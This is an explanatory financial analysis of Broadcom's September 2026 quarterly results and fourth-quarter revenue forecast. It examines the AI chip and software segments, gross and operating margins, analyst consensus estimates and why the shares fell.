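# Investor reaction to Broadcom's September 2026 earnings and fourth-quarter guidance

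## Broadcom's business and how quarterly forecasts are judged

On September 2, 2026, the US chip and software company Broadcom reported record quarterly results and forecast revenue of about $34.8 billion for August to October, 93% more than in the same months of 2025. Analysts had expected $35.03 billion on average, according to figures from the data firm LSEG in a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026). The shares fell in evening trading, recovered part of the loss while Broadcom's executives spoke to analysts, and closed 2.7% lower the next day, while the wider market rose.

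### What Broadcom sells

Broadcom reports two segments, semiconductors and infrastructure software. Chips made up 70% of revenue in the quarter to August 2 and software 30%, according to its earnings release (Broadcom, 2026). A year earlier, the split was 57% to 43%. Software revenue grew by 29% over the year, but chip revenue more than doubled, and AI data centers account for nearly all of that increase.

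The table divides the quarter's revenue by product line. The split between accelerators and networking is based on CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), which quotes Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, as saying that accelerators brought in 73% of AI revenue.

| Product line | What it includes | Approximate share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom AI accelerators | Processors that Broadcom develops with one customer for that customer's AI work | 41% |
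| AI networking | Switches, optical parts and other chips that connect processors in AI data centers | 15% |
| Other semiconductors | Chips for phones, storage, broadband and industry | 14% |
| Infrastructure software | VMware, mainframe software, security software | 30% |

A large AI model runs across thousands of processors that must constantly exchange data, and Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips route that traffic. The newest, the Tomahawk 6, moves 102.4 terabits a second and entered volume production in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Customers use Tomahawk chips with Nvidia-style processors as well as with Broadcom's own accelerators, so Broadcom also earns money from data centers where another company supplies the computing chips.

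Broadcom's other semiconductors are its older product lines. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for fiscal 2025, lists radio filters and Wi-Fi chips for phones, hard-disk controllers, set-top boxes and factory sensors, among other products. Most of the software revenue comes from VMware, which Broadcom bought in November 2023. VMware's products let a company divide its own servers into many virtual machines and run them as a private cloud. Software segment revenue rose from $7.6 billion in fiscal 2023 to $27.0 billion in fiscal 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Software costs little to reproduce, so Broadcom kept about 93 cents of each dollar of software revenue after direct costs in fiscal 2025, compared with 68 cents for chips. Its overall gross margin (revenue minus the cost of goods sold, as a share of revenue) therefore tends to fall when chip revenue grows faster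 than software revenue.

Broadcom pays outside foundries, including Taiwan's TSMC, to make most of its chips, and runs its own plants for some specialties, such as phone filters and lasers. Outsourcing keeps its spending on plants and equipment low, at $0.5 billion in a quarter with $29.6 billion of revenue. It also means Broadcom can raise its output only as fast as its suppliers can.

### Custom accelerators, GPUs and Google's TPU

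Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia sells most of them. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% in May 2026. Nvidia sells every buyer the same general-purpose chip, along with software that can run almost any AI model on it. A custom accelerator is less flexible because its designers know roughly which calculations one customer needs and leave out circuitry those calculations would not use. Broadcom calls its custom accelerators XPUs, where the X stands for any application. Engineers also use the older, broader term ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit.

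The industry analysts in Tech Brew's *Can custom AI chips challenge Nvidia?* (2025) agreed that the appeal of custom chips is better performance on a set workload for less power and money. But Alvin Nguyen of Forrester said a buyer ties itself to one kind of AI work while Nvidia releases a new chip every year. Gaurav Gupta of Gartner described the design process as very expensive, with several rounds before a chip performs well enough, and the customer also needs custom software. Only the largest cloud companies and AI developers buy enough chips to make this worthwhile, so Broadcom's accelerator revenue depends on a handful of customers, and a delay at one of them can affect a quarterly forecast.

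Broadcom and Nvidia disagree about whether custom chips (ASICs) now beat GPUs. Tan told analysts on September 2 that OpenAI's first Broadcom chip, Jalapeno, could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. Nvidia had claimed in November 2025 that its GPUs offer more performance and versatility than ASICs, in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google TPUs garner attention as AI chip alternative* (2025). Each company was describing its own product, and Tan's comparison was for OpenAI's workloads, which Jalapeno was designed to run.

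Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, is the oldest of the large custom chip programs. Google decides what the chip should compute, and it owns the architecture, the instruction set (the list of basic operations the chip can perform) and the software, according to Tom's Hardware. It also fits the chip to its own AI models. Vahdat explained in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the on-chip memory of one new TPU to hold the working data of models that reason at length. Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a physical layout that a factory can produce. It adds its own circuits, in particular the SerDes, which move data on and off the chip at high speed, and it handles packaging and testing. TSMC fabricates the silicon, and Broadcom ships the finished chips. Tan expects TPUs to bring in several tens of billions of dollars a year. In April 2026 the two companies signed a long-term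 agreement covering future TPU generations, which Broadcom disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2026).

Google also works with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek on the TPU, having brought it in for part of the seventh generation, called Ironwood. According to Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka*, MediaTek's costs were about 20 to 30% below those of alternative partners. The eighth generation comes as two chips, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. When Google announced the pair, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) linked the 8t to Broadcom and reported that MediaTek was taking the lead on the 8i. Yet on the September call Tan said that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i. Both companies may supply versions of it, but Vahdat's announcement mentioned neither company. It is safe to say only that Broadcom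 helps to design and ships some versions of the TPU.

### The fiscal calendar

Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 began on November 3, 2025 and ended on November 1, 2026. Its third quarter closed on August 2, and its fourth ran from August 3 to November 1, or roughly August to October. Broadcom's annual figures for 2027 cover the year beginning in November 2026.

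About a third of the fourth quarter had passed by September 2, so Broadcom's managers could largely see the results for only the first of the three months they were forecasting. Broadcom will publish the actual figures after the market closes on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

### A results day, in order

Broadcom's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange, whose regular session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. Eastern time. Extended trading takes place before the market opens (4:00 to 9:30 a.m.) and after it closes (4:00 to 8:00 p.m.), according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Most large US companies publish their results during those hours so that investors have some time to read them before the regular session.

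Regular trading ended at 4:00 p.m. on September 2, which set the closing price that investors would use to measure the reaction. Broadcom (2026) published its press release at 4:15, and people and computer programs that had seen only the headline numbers began trading immediately. Far fewer shares trade in the evening than during the day, so a modest order can move the price further.

The conference call began at 5:00 p.m. On these calls, executives read prepared remarks and then take questions from analysts, who work mostly for banks and brokerages and publish forecasts and recommendations on the shares. A call can considerably change investors' view of the results, because a company may hold back information for it. Broadcom's release gave a forecast for only one quarter. Tan gave the AI revenue figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 on the call, after some investors could already have sold at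 4:20 p.m. without knowing them.

Analysts then updated their spreadsheets and sent clients notes with new estimates and target prices. This work goes on through the evening and into the next morning. Duprey (2026), in *Broadcom's Q3 Beats the Street*, described analysts on September 3 as scrambling to revise their models after management's comments on the two later years. Early trading resumed at 4:00 a.m., and the regular session opened at 9:30, the first in which most shareholders could act. The usual measure of a reaction to evening results is therefore the change from one regular close to the next, here from September 2 to September 3.

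In August, Nasdaq was planning to fill the overnight gap in trading with a session from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., starting on December 6, 2026 if regulators and market systems were ready (Investing.com, *Nasdaq plans nearly 23-hour trading day from December*, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised companies to expect thinner trading and larger price swings in those hours. If the session opens on time, Broadcom's December 9 results will be its first after which investors can trade the stock on Nasdaq almost without a break.

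### Guidance, consensus and adjusted figures

Guidance is a company's published forecast of its revenue or profit for a coming period. US companies do not have to give guidance, and those that do choose what it covers. Broadcom's formal guidance on September 2 was for revenue of approximately $34.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of approximately 66% of that revenue. Each was a single figure, while many companies give a range. The forecast of $21.7 billion for AI chips, which drew much of the attention, was in a statement from Tan at the top of the release, not in the formal outlook. Broadcom calls its guidance "only an estimate of what the Company believes is realizable" as of the release date, and accepts no duty to update it unless the law requires it to.

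The consensus estimate is the average of analysts' published forecasts, as compiled by a data firm such as LSEG. Data firms survey different sets of analysts, so their averages differ a little, and a company's forecast can fall short of one firm's average by more than another's. The average also doesn't show how much the analysts' forecasts vary.

Analysts usually forecast adjusted profit, also called non-GAAP profit because it departs from GAAP, the accounting rules that US companies must follow. Broadcom's adjusted figures leave out several costs. Share-based pay and the amortization of acquisitions, each about $2.0 billion in the quarter to August 2, account for nearly all of the difference in operating profit. The amortization arises because when Broadcom buys a company, it records the company's technology and customer relationships as assets and charges their cost against profit over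 a number of years. Excluding these and some smaller charges raises third-quarter operating profit from $16.0 billion to $20.1 billion, or from 54% of revenue to 68%. After interest and tax, adjusted earnings per share are $3.32, compared with $2.68 under GAAP.

Amortization can reasonably be ignored, since the money was spent when the purchase closed. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify because, although it uses no cash, it gives employees part of the company and leaves other shareholders with a smaller part. Broadcom itself warns readers not to assume the excluded items are rare or one-off. Judging an earnings surprise requires a forecast and a result measured on the same basis. Analysts had expected adjusted earnings of $3.24 a share, so the comparable result is $3.32.

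### Why the gap matters more than the growth

A share price already contains what investors expect. If they foresee a strong quarter, they bid the shares up in advance, and the announcement of that strong quarter gives them no reason to pay more. The price moves on the difference between the news and the expectation. An invented example:

Suppose investors expect a company to forecast revenue of $10.0 billion. It forecasts $9.8 billion, 40% more than a year ago, and the shares fall. If investors had expected $9.5 billion, the same forecast would have lifted the shares.

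Nobody can observe investors' expectations directly, so the consensus estimate serves as a proxy. It is a less accurate proxy for a company that beats the estimates every time. Duprey counted September's results as Broadcom's ninth quarterly beat in a row. After eight, many investors presumably expected another, so a result slightly above the consensus would not have surprised them.

The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of the size of the price move. A share's value depends on many years of profit, so a $0.2 billion shortfall in one quarter's revenue hardly changes the value of a company that expects $34.8 billion in that quarter. The shortfall matters mainly as evidence about later quarters, which investors can interpret differently. On September 2, investors received results above the estimates, a forecast below them, and a new outlook for the next two years, all within about two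 hours. The closing price on September 3 reflects all three.

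## What Broadcom reported and forecast on September 2

Broadcom's revenue in the quarter that ended August 2 was $29.59 billion, up 86% from a year earlier and a third from the previous quarter. AI semiconductor revenue, which comes from accelerators and networking chips, was $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter. Software revenue rose 29% to $8.75 billion, and adjusted earnings rose 96% to $3.32 a share. Broadcom had forecast most of this growth in June.

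### The third quarter against the June guidance

On June 3, Broadcom (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of about $29.4 billion, including $16.0 billion from AI chips. Tan gave the rest of the breakdown on that day's call (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). The table compares the June forecast with the results and adds Broadcom's September forecast for the fourth quarter.

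| Revenue, $ billions | June forecast for Q3 | Q3 result | September forecast for Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI semiconductors | 16.0 | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Other semiconductors | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Infrastructure software | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Total | 29.4 | 29.6 | 34.8 |

AI revenue beat the June forecast by $0.7 billion, or about 4%. The other two revenue lines together fell short by about $0.5 billion, so total revenue exceeded guidance by only $0.2 billion, or less than 1%.

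Most of the shortfall was in the older chip lines. In June, Tan had cited more than $6 billion of new orders for these chips, against $4.2 billion of sales, as a clear sign of a full cyclical recovery. Sales then stayed flat. In September, Tan told analysts that sales of these chips were $4.2 billion and that broadband and server storage had grown while wireless had declined, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Subtracting AI revenue from the segment total gives $4.1 billion, and rounding explains the difference.

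Software missed its forecast by much less, about $0.15 billion. Its revenue grew by 29%, but that overstates the underlying pace. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and similar contracts, grew by 15%, down from 17% in the second quarter. Reported software revenue rose by only 9% in the second quarter. It evidently fluctuates around a steadier trend, so neither 29% nor 9% is a good guide to normal growth.

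Adjusted operating profit beat Broadcom's guidance by a little more than revenue did. The company had forecast 67% of revenue, or about $19.7 billion, and reported $20.1 billion, or 67.9%.

Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was $13.7 billion, or 46% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Customers' unpaid bills rose by $2.9 billion over the quarter, which tied up some cash. These bills grew more slowly than revenue, so there is no sign that Broadcom was raising its sales by giving customers longer to pay. Broadcom used $5.6 billion to repay debt and $3.1 billion for dividends. It bought back no shares, after repurchasing $8.5 billion worth in the first half of the year.

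### What the $34.8 billion forecast consists of

In the fourth-quarter forecast, total revenue would rise by $5.2 billion from the third quarter, and AI chips would account for $5.0 billion of that. Other semiconductors would add roughly $0.3 billion, and software would fall by less than $0.1 billion. AI's share of revenue would reach 62%, up from 49% in the second quarter and 56% in the third.

Broadcom's executives gave slightly different forecasts for non-AI semiconductors. Tan forecast $4.3 billion, up 5% on the quarter. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, forecast $26.1 billion for all semiconductors, which leaves $4.4 billion after subtracting AI. The higher figure is probably right, since it makes the three revenue lines add up to $34.8 billion and is 5% above the $4.2 billion Tan had just reported. The growth rates Broadcom gave imply about $4.6 billion of such sales in the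 same quarter of 2025, so even the higher figure would be a small decline over the year, and the recovery Tan described in June had still not shown up in revenue.

Tan said the AI figure reflected shipments Broadcom had planned. The company planned to speed up deliveries of Google's Ironwood TPU to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and to ship the newer TPU 8i to Google in high volume. It would also continue delivering Jalapeno to OpenAI and begin production shipments of MTIA, Meta's custom accelerator. Tan expected accelerator and networking revenue each to triple over the year.

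In the press release, Tan said AI revenue was set to "accelerate" to $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter. Year-over-year growth would rise from 221% in the third quarter to 236%, but quarter-over-quarter growth would slow from 54% to 30%. The quarterly increase in dollars would also shrink, from $5.9 billion to $5.0 billion.

### How much was new in the $58 billion full-year figure

Tan also raised his forecast for fiscal 2026 AI revenue from $56 billion to $58 billion. The quarterly figures roughly add up to that total. In June he had put first-half AI revenue at about $19 billion, of which the second quarter accounted for $10.8 billion. Adding $16.7 billion for the third quarter and the forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth gives $57.4 billion. The total would round to $58 billion if first-half revenue was at least $19.1 billion before rounding.

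Broadcom's June figures had already implied about $21 billion for the fourth quarter, which is $56 billion minus $19 billion for the first half and $16.0 billion for the third quarter. The September forecast was only about $0.7 billion higher, and Broadcom had beaten its third-quarter guidance by another $0.7 billion. Together these add up to $1.4 billion, which rounding turned into an increase of $2 billion.

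Analysts could also estimate fourth-quarter AI revenue from Tan's statement in June that AI revenue in the second half would be double that of the first. Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked him to reconcile this with the $56 billion, and Tan replied that the numbers were consistent. Doubling the first half's $19 billion gives $38 billion for the second half. Subtracting the third quarter's $16.0 billion leaves $22 billion for the fourth.

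In September, third-quarter AI revenue and the fourth-quarter forecast totaled $38.4 billion, almost exactly the doubling Tan had described. Investors could have calculated in June that fourth-quarter AI revenue would be $21 billion to $22 billion, and Broadcom's $21.7 billion forecast was within that range. The higher annual figure was good news mainly because it confirmed the plan.

### Why gross margin is falling

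Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, is shrinking. So far, the company has more than offset this by holding down its other costs. The table shows adjusted gross margin and adjusted operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administrative costs. For the forecast quarter, operating expenses are the difference between Broadcom's forecasts for the two margins.

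| Adjusted figures | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, $ billions | 16.0 | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| Gross margin | 78.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 73% |
| Operating expenses, share of revenue | 12.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 7% |
| Operating margin | 65.5% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 66% |

The decline itself was not a surprise. A year earlier, Broadcom had already told investors to expect a drop of about 0.7 percentage points in the following quarter, according to the financial data site Alpha Spread. In June it forecast 74% for the third quarter, slightly below the actual 75%.

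Broadcom attributes the fall to its product mix, which is changing in two ways. One is the shift from software, which had a gross margin of 94% in the third quarter, to chips, which had a margin of 67%. (Thuener first gave the chip margin as 76% and corrected herself later in the call. Only 67% fits the company's total.) Kirsten Spears, Thuener's predecessor, gave the same explanation in June, saying that the coming decline reflected the balance between the two segments and not a structural change in chip margins.

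If each segment had kept its second-quarter margin, the shift from software to chips would have lowered Broadcom's gross margin by about 0.6 points, but the company's margin actually fell by 2.1 points. Most of the remaining decline came from within the chip business, whose gross margin dropped from 70% to 67% in three months.

The other shift, from networking chips to accelerators, explains why. Spears had said that custom chips such as the TPU carry lower margins, while AI networking has "very rich margins". Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter but only 27% in the third. In dollars, networking revenue barely changed, while accelerator revenue rose from roughly $6.6 billion to $12.2 billion.

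Memory adds to the pressure. An accelerator needs fast memory packaged close to the processor, and newer designs use more of it. Thuener named this growing memory content as one reason for the 73% forecast. Broadcom doesn't make the memory, so it must buy it in, which raises its costs along with the price of the finished part. An invented example shows the effect:

Suppose an accelerator sells for $100 and costs $30 to produce, a gross margin of 70%. The next version contains an additional $20 of memory, and the seller raises the price by $20. The seller still makes $70, but its gross margin falls to 58%.

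The seller in this example is no worse off. Gross margin can therefore fall while profit stays the same or rises, and a lower margin alone doesn't show that customers have forced prices down. Broadcom does not publish separate margins for accelerators and networking, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decline comes from memory and how much from the terms it gives its largest customers.

### Does operating margin settle the matter?

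Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the call how the accelerator mix and rising memory costs would affect gross margins in 2027 and 2028. Thuener declined to look that far ahead, saying that Broadcom forecasts margins one quarter at a time. Tan then told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, as CRN also reported. He reasoned that revenue is growing far faster than operating expenses, so Broadcom can hold its operating margin even while accelerators lower its gross margin.

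The past year's results support him. Revenue grew by 86% while adjusted operating expenses rose by less than 3%, to $2.1 billion. Expenses fell by 5.7 points as a share of revenue, which more than offset a 3.4-point fall in gross margin, so operating margin rose by more than 2 points. The chip segment's operating margin rose by 4.4 points over the year, to 61%.

Tan credited the improvement in Broadcom's operating margin to growth outpacing expenses, but the latest quarter fits that argument less well. The company's operating margin rose by 0.6 points from the second quarter, but the margin of the chip segment, which includes AI chips, slipped from 62% to 61%. The improvement came from software, whose margin rose from 79% to 84% because its revenue jumped while its expenses fell. Broadcom expects software revenue to level off in the fourth quarter.

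For the fourth quarter, Broadcom forecast an operating margin of 66%. Thuener called this flat from a year ago, which it is, but it is also nearly 2 points lower than in the quarter she had just reported. The forecast makes it possible to work out how much profit the additional revenue brings:

- An operating margin of 66% on $34.8 billion is a profit of $22.97 billion, or $2.87 billion more than in the third quarter.
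- Revenue rises by $5.21 billion.
- Dividing $2.87 billion by $5.21 billion gives 0.55, so each added dollar of revenue brings about 55 cents of operating profit.

In the third quarter, Broadcom made an average of 68 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, and about 70 cents on each dollar of revenue added since the second quarter. The 70 cents included the jump in software profit. Judging by the segment margins, each added dollar of chip revenue brought in about 58 cents. The forecast figure is close to 58 cents because almost all the new revenue comes from AI chips. It looks more like the ordinary profitability of the chip business without help from software than a sudden deterioration.

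The 55 cents is approximate. Broadcom rounds its margin forecast to the nearest percentage point, and rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from about 52 to 58 cents. The forecast may also be cautious, since the third-quarter operating margin came in 0.9 points above guidance. If the fourth-quarter margin beats guidance by the same amount, the figure would rise to about 61 cents, still well under the average.

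Tan's argument is also limited because operating margin can't exceed gross margin, and operating expenses already take only 7% of revenue. Over the past year, Broadcom added 5.7 points to operating margin by growing revenue faster than expenses. To gain as much again, it would have to bring expenses down to little more than 1% of revenue. Even if revenue doubled and expenses didn't rise, the gain would be about 3.5 points, roughly what gross margin lost in the past year. The forecast already shows little offset from expenses, which stay steady as a share of revenue while gross margin falls by 2 points and operating margin by almost as much.

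Tan is right that gross margin alone is a poor guide to Broadcom's performance, but operating margin will probably fall too if accelerators keep growing faster than everything else. The amount of profit makes a better case for the business than either margin. Under the forecast, operating profit would still rise 14% in one quarter, while revenue would rise 18%. Broadcom did not forecast fourth-quarter earnings per share, but Thuener gave a tax rate of 16% and a share count of 4.94 billion. If interest and other income stay at third-quarter levels, the forecast implies earnings of about $3.80 a share, compared with $3.32.

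### Higher capital expenditure

Broadcom also plans to spend more on its own factories. Capital expenditure was $0.14 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $0.23 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $0.53 billion in the third. Thuener forecast $1.4 billion for the fourth quarter, more than the previous three quarters combined. That would be 4% of revenue, up from just under 2%.

The new money is for parts that are in short supply around the processors, which TSMC will still make. One is the substrate, the layered base that connects a chip to the circuit board. Broadcom is building its own substrate plant in Singapore, which Tan expects to start up in fiscal 2027 and to relieve a key bottleneck. Another is lasers, which send data between racks of processors as light through optical fiber. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor business, said Broadcom was more than tripling the size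 of its laser factories in the United States and Singapore year on year, and would expand them significantly again over the next two years. Tan said demand for lasers was fast outgrowing the whole industry's supply.

This spending reduces free cash flow immediately but operating profit only gradually, because Broadcom spreads the cost of the equipment over the years it is in use. Tan's preferred measure therefore leaves most of it out for now. The planned increase of about $0.9 billion is still small for a company of this size, at roughly 6% of third-quarter free cash flow. If the plants ease the shortages, Broadcom could also ship more than it has promised. Tan said on the call that customers wanted more chips than his forecasts allowed for.

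At the end of the September call, Ji Yoo, Broadcom's head of investor relations, said the company planned to report fourth-quarter results on December 9, 2026.

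## Why the revenue forecast counted as weak

Broadcom's revenue forecast of $34.8 billion was 0.7% below the average estimate reported by Reuters and 0.3% above the average that some other publications used. Any shortfall was probably outside AI chips. The forecast looked weak mainly because Broadcom's previous three forecasts had been well above the estimates, as had Nvidia's forecast a week earlier.

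### How data firms arrive at different averages

LSEG, Bloomberg and FactSet collect forecasts from banks and brokerages and publish averages for headline items such as revenue and earnings per share. S&P Global's Visible Alpha averages analysts' detailed spreadsheets line by line. Before Broadcom's March results, for example, Negi (2026) of S&P Global cited Visible Alpha averages of $19.2 billion for total revenue, $8.2 billion for AI chips and $5.9 billion for accelerators alone.

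The firms survey different analysts and have their own rules for dropping old forecasts and for handling analysts who calculate profit differently from the rest. An average also depends on when it is taken, since it changes whenever an analyst updates a forecast.

Average earnings estimates can differ widely between sources. For the quarter to early November 2025, StockStory's *AVGO Q3 Deep Dive* gave an average of $1.87 a share, while Benzinga gave $1.72. Broadcom earned $1.95, so it beat one estimate by 4% and the other by 13%. For the third quarter of 2026, LSEG's average was $3.24 and Benzinga's was $3.16, and Broadcom earned $3.32.

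Revenue estimates for the third and fourth quarters of 2026 were closer together. Rooprai, reporting for Reuters on September 2, used LSEG's averages. Matt Britzman (2026) of the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown also used LSEG's figures in *Broadcom (Q3 Results)* but gave a lower fourth-quarter estimate, perhaps because he collected it at a different time. INDmoney (2026) compared the forecast with LSEG's and FactSet's averages. TheStreet Pro's *Broadcom Update Keeps Eyes on the Prize* gave the same fourth-quarter figure as FactSet. Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) did not name its data provider, but its fourth-quarter figure matches Bloomberg's average of about $35.05 billion.

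| Average revenue estimate, $ billions | Q3 (result: 29.59) | Q4 (forecast: 34.8) | Q4 forecast against estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Futurum Research | 29.45 | 35.05 | −0.7% |
| Rooprai (LSEG) | 29.36 | 35.03 | −0.7% |
| Britzman (LSEG) | 29.4 | 34.9 | −0.3% |
| INDmoney (FactSet for Q4) | 29.49 | 34.68 | +0.3% |
| TheStreet Pro | 29.24 | 34.68 | +0.3% |

The third-quarter result beat all of these averages by 0.3% to 1.2%. For the fourth quarter, the highest and lowest averages differ by $0.37 billion, more than the $0.23 billion by which the forecast missed LSEG's figure. Whether Broadcom's forecast was above or below expectations therefore depended on the data firm. *Broadcom AI Bonanza Keeps Growing, But AVGO Investors Want More* (2026), published by the market news service Briefing.com, called it modestly above expectations, while Futurum Research called it modestly below.

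### The shortfall was probably outside AI chips

Broadcom's AI forecast of $21.7 billion was 1.7% above Visible Alpha's average of $21.33 billion, which Rooprai also reported. Futurum Research gave almost the same average, $21.34 billion. If analysts expected less from AI than Broadcom forecast but more in total, they must have expected more from software and the older chip lines. A subtraction gives a rough size for the difference:

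- LSEG's total of $35.03 billion minus Visible Alpha's $21.33 billion for AI leaves $13.7 billion for everything else.
- Broadcom's total of $34.8 billion minus its $21.7 billion for AI leaves $13.1 billion.
- The difference is $0.6 billion.

The result is uncertain because LSEG and Visible Alpha don't survey the same analysts. Using FactSet's total instead of LSEG's reduces the difference to about $0.25 billion. LSEG's analysts may also have expected more AI revenue. For the whole shortfall to be in AI chips, they would have had to expect about $21.9 billion of AI revenue on average. Neither published average is that high, though some individual analysts may have expected that much, since Tan's remark in June about doubling AI revenue in the second half implied $22 billion.

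Coverage of the forecast gave no separate fourth-quarter averages for software and older chips, which would settle the question. Broadcom's June forecasts for the third quarter, which put software and older chips together at $13.4 billion, offer a check. An analyst who trusted that figure and added 2% growth for the next quarter would have expected $13.7 billion, the same amount the subtraction gives.

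The two lines brought in $12.9 billion in the third quarter, $0.5 billion less than Broadcom had forecast. Analysts did not know this when they made their fourth-quarter estimates, so most of the apparent shortfall in the new forecast was probably the third-quarter shortfall carried forward. Software accounts for little of it if StreetAccount, FactSet's news service, had the right average of analysts' third-quarter estimates. That average was $8.82 billion for software, according to 金融界's *博通Q3营收同比“仅”增长86%，预计未来两年AI芯片销售将大幅增长* (2026), and the result was $8.75 billion.

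StreetAccount's estimate for chips is harder to use. Both 金融界 and SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) compared the third quarter's $16.7 billion of AI revenue with an average of $15.2 billion, which would be a 10% beat. But Broadcom had forecast $16.0 billion in June, and analysts had little reason to expect so much less. Subtracting the estimates for software and older chips from LSEG's total also leaves about $16.0 billion. The $15.2 billion probably included forecasts from before June or measured something else, and a beat of about 4% is more realistic.

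Rooprai's first explanation of the forecast is therefore doubtful. Rooprai opened that report by treating the low total as a sign that intense competition could limit Broadcom's gains from custom processors, but those processors belong to the one part of the forecast that was above estimates. A later Reuters version, carried by The Standard, opened instead with the strong AI forecasts for the next two years. Competition could still reduce Broadcom's sales in later years, but a $0.2 billion gap in total revenue is poor evidence that it will.

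Broadcom's profit forecast may have fallen short of expectations by more than its revenue forecast did. According to INDmoney, analysts expected an adjusted operating margin of about 66.5%, and Broadcom forecast 66%. Applying the expected margin to LSEG's revenue estimate gives a profit of $23.3 billion, compared with $23.0 billion under Broadcom's forecast. The shortfall is about 1.4%, twice that in revenue. Lower-than-expected software sales could explain the difference, because software is far more profitable than chips, but so could rounding in Broadcom's margin forecast.

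### Why investors wanted more than the average

Analysts try to predict the revenue a company will report. The company's own guidance is usually slightly lower than that revenue, because managers would rather beat their forecast than miss it. A company that guides slightly below the analysts' consensus may therefore still report revenue that matches it.

Broadcom's recent record shows how cautious its guidance is and what investors had come to expect from it. The table lists its forecasts and results alongside comparisons from StockStory for December, Barchart for March and Stock Market Nerd for June, and LSEG's average for September. These sources may rely on different data firms, so small differences between the rows mean little.

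| Date of forecast | Quarter | Revenue forecast, $ billions | Forecast against average estimate | Result against forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Q1 2026 | 19.1 | +4.4% | +1.1% |
| March 2026 | Q2 2026 | 22.0 | +7.4% | +0.9% |
| June 2026 | Q3 2026 | 29.4 | +3.0% | +0.6% |
| September 2026 | Q4 2026 | 34.8 | −0.7% | due December 9 |

In the past three quarters, Broadcom's revenue exceeded its guidance by about 1% or less. A similar margin over the $34.8 billion forecast would put fourth-quarter revenue at $35.0 billion to $35.2 billion, which is at or slightly above LSEG's average analyst estimate.

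But investors had grown used to better forecasts, since each of the previous three was at least 3% above analysts' average estimate. A forecast 3% above LSEG's average in September would have been about $36.1 billion. Broadcom's forecast was $1.3 billion below that, compared with $0.2 billion below LSEG's average. The $36.1 billion figure is only an extrapolation from three quarters, and nobody seems to have published it as an expectation, but it gives an idea of the scale of the disappointment.

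Traders call an unofficial expectation of this kind a whisper number. It is hard to verify because no data firm collects the hopes of the investors who own the shares. The evidence for one in September is indirect. *Broadcom AI Bonanza Keeps Growing, But AVGO Investors Want More* described investors as positioned for another significant increase in the forecast. Patrick Moorhead of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy said in the Reuters report in The Standard that the customer deployments through 2028 that Tan had described closed "most of the gap to what the market wanted". Neither gave a figure for what investors had wanted.

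A large surprise was also less likely this time because Broadcom's June figures had already implied fourth-quarter AI revenue of $21 billion to $22 billion, and analysts had three months to include that in their forecasts.

CRN reported that some analysts on the call thought the outlook seemed conservative. Tan replied that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" but had to consider whether customers would be able to install the chips on time. He called the outlook "carefully structured" and said he would raise it if Broadcom secured more supply. His remarks suggest deliberate caution, but they may not explain the fourth-quarter forecast. Tan was defending Broadcom's outlook in general, including the years after 2026, and the fourth quarter was already a month old, with its shipments largely planned.

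*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), by Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki, examined analysts' earnings forecasts for US companies, mainly from the 1980s and 1990s. Analysts tended to start out too optimistic and then lower their estimates until the company could beat them when it announced its results. The pattern was strongest where the company or its managers sold shares after the announcement, which gave managers a reason to want good news then.

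In recent quarters, Broadcom's guidance raised analysts' estimates, and the company still beat them slightly. Before the June forecast, the average estimate for third-quarter revenue was about $28.5 billion, judging by a percentage from Stock Market Nerd. By September 2, LSEG's average had risen to $29.36 billion, almost exactly the $29.4 billion Broadcom had forecast. Broadcom then reported slightly more than both figures. Since investors had come to expect a small beat, they had good reason to focus on the next forecast.

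### Nvidia's forecast a week earlier

On August 26, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter. The forecast was 3.6% above analysts' average estimate, which Kwon (2026) put at about $104.2 billion in *'엔비디아 라이벌' 브로드컴, 3분기 매출 40조…4분기 전망은 기대 하회*. Kwon wrote that this had raised expectations for AI chip companies generally. TheStreet Pro wrote that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stunned investors by forecasting revenue growth of more than 70% for the following year while supply was still limited.

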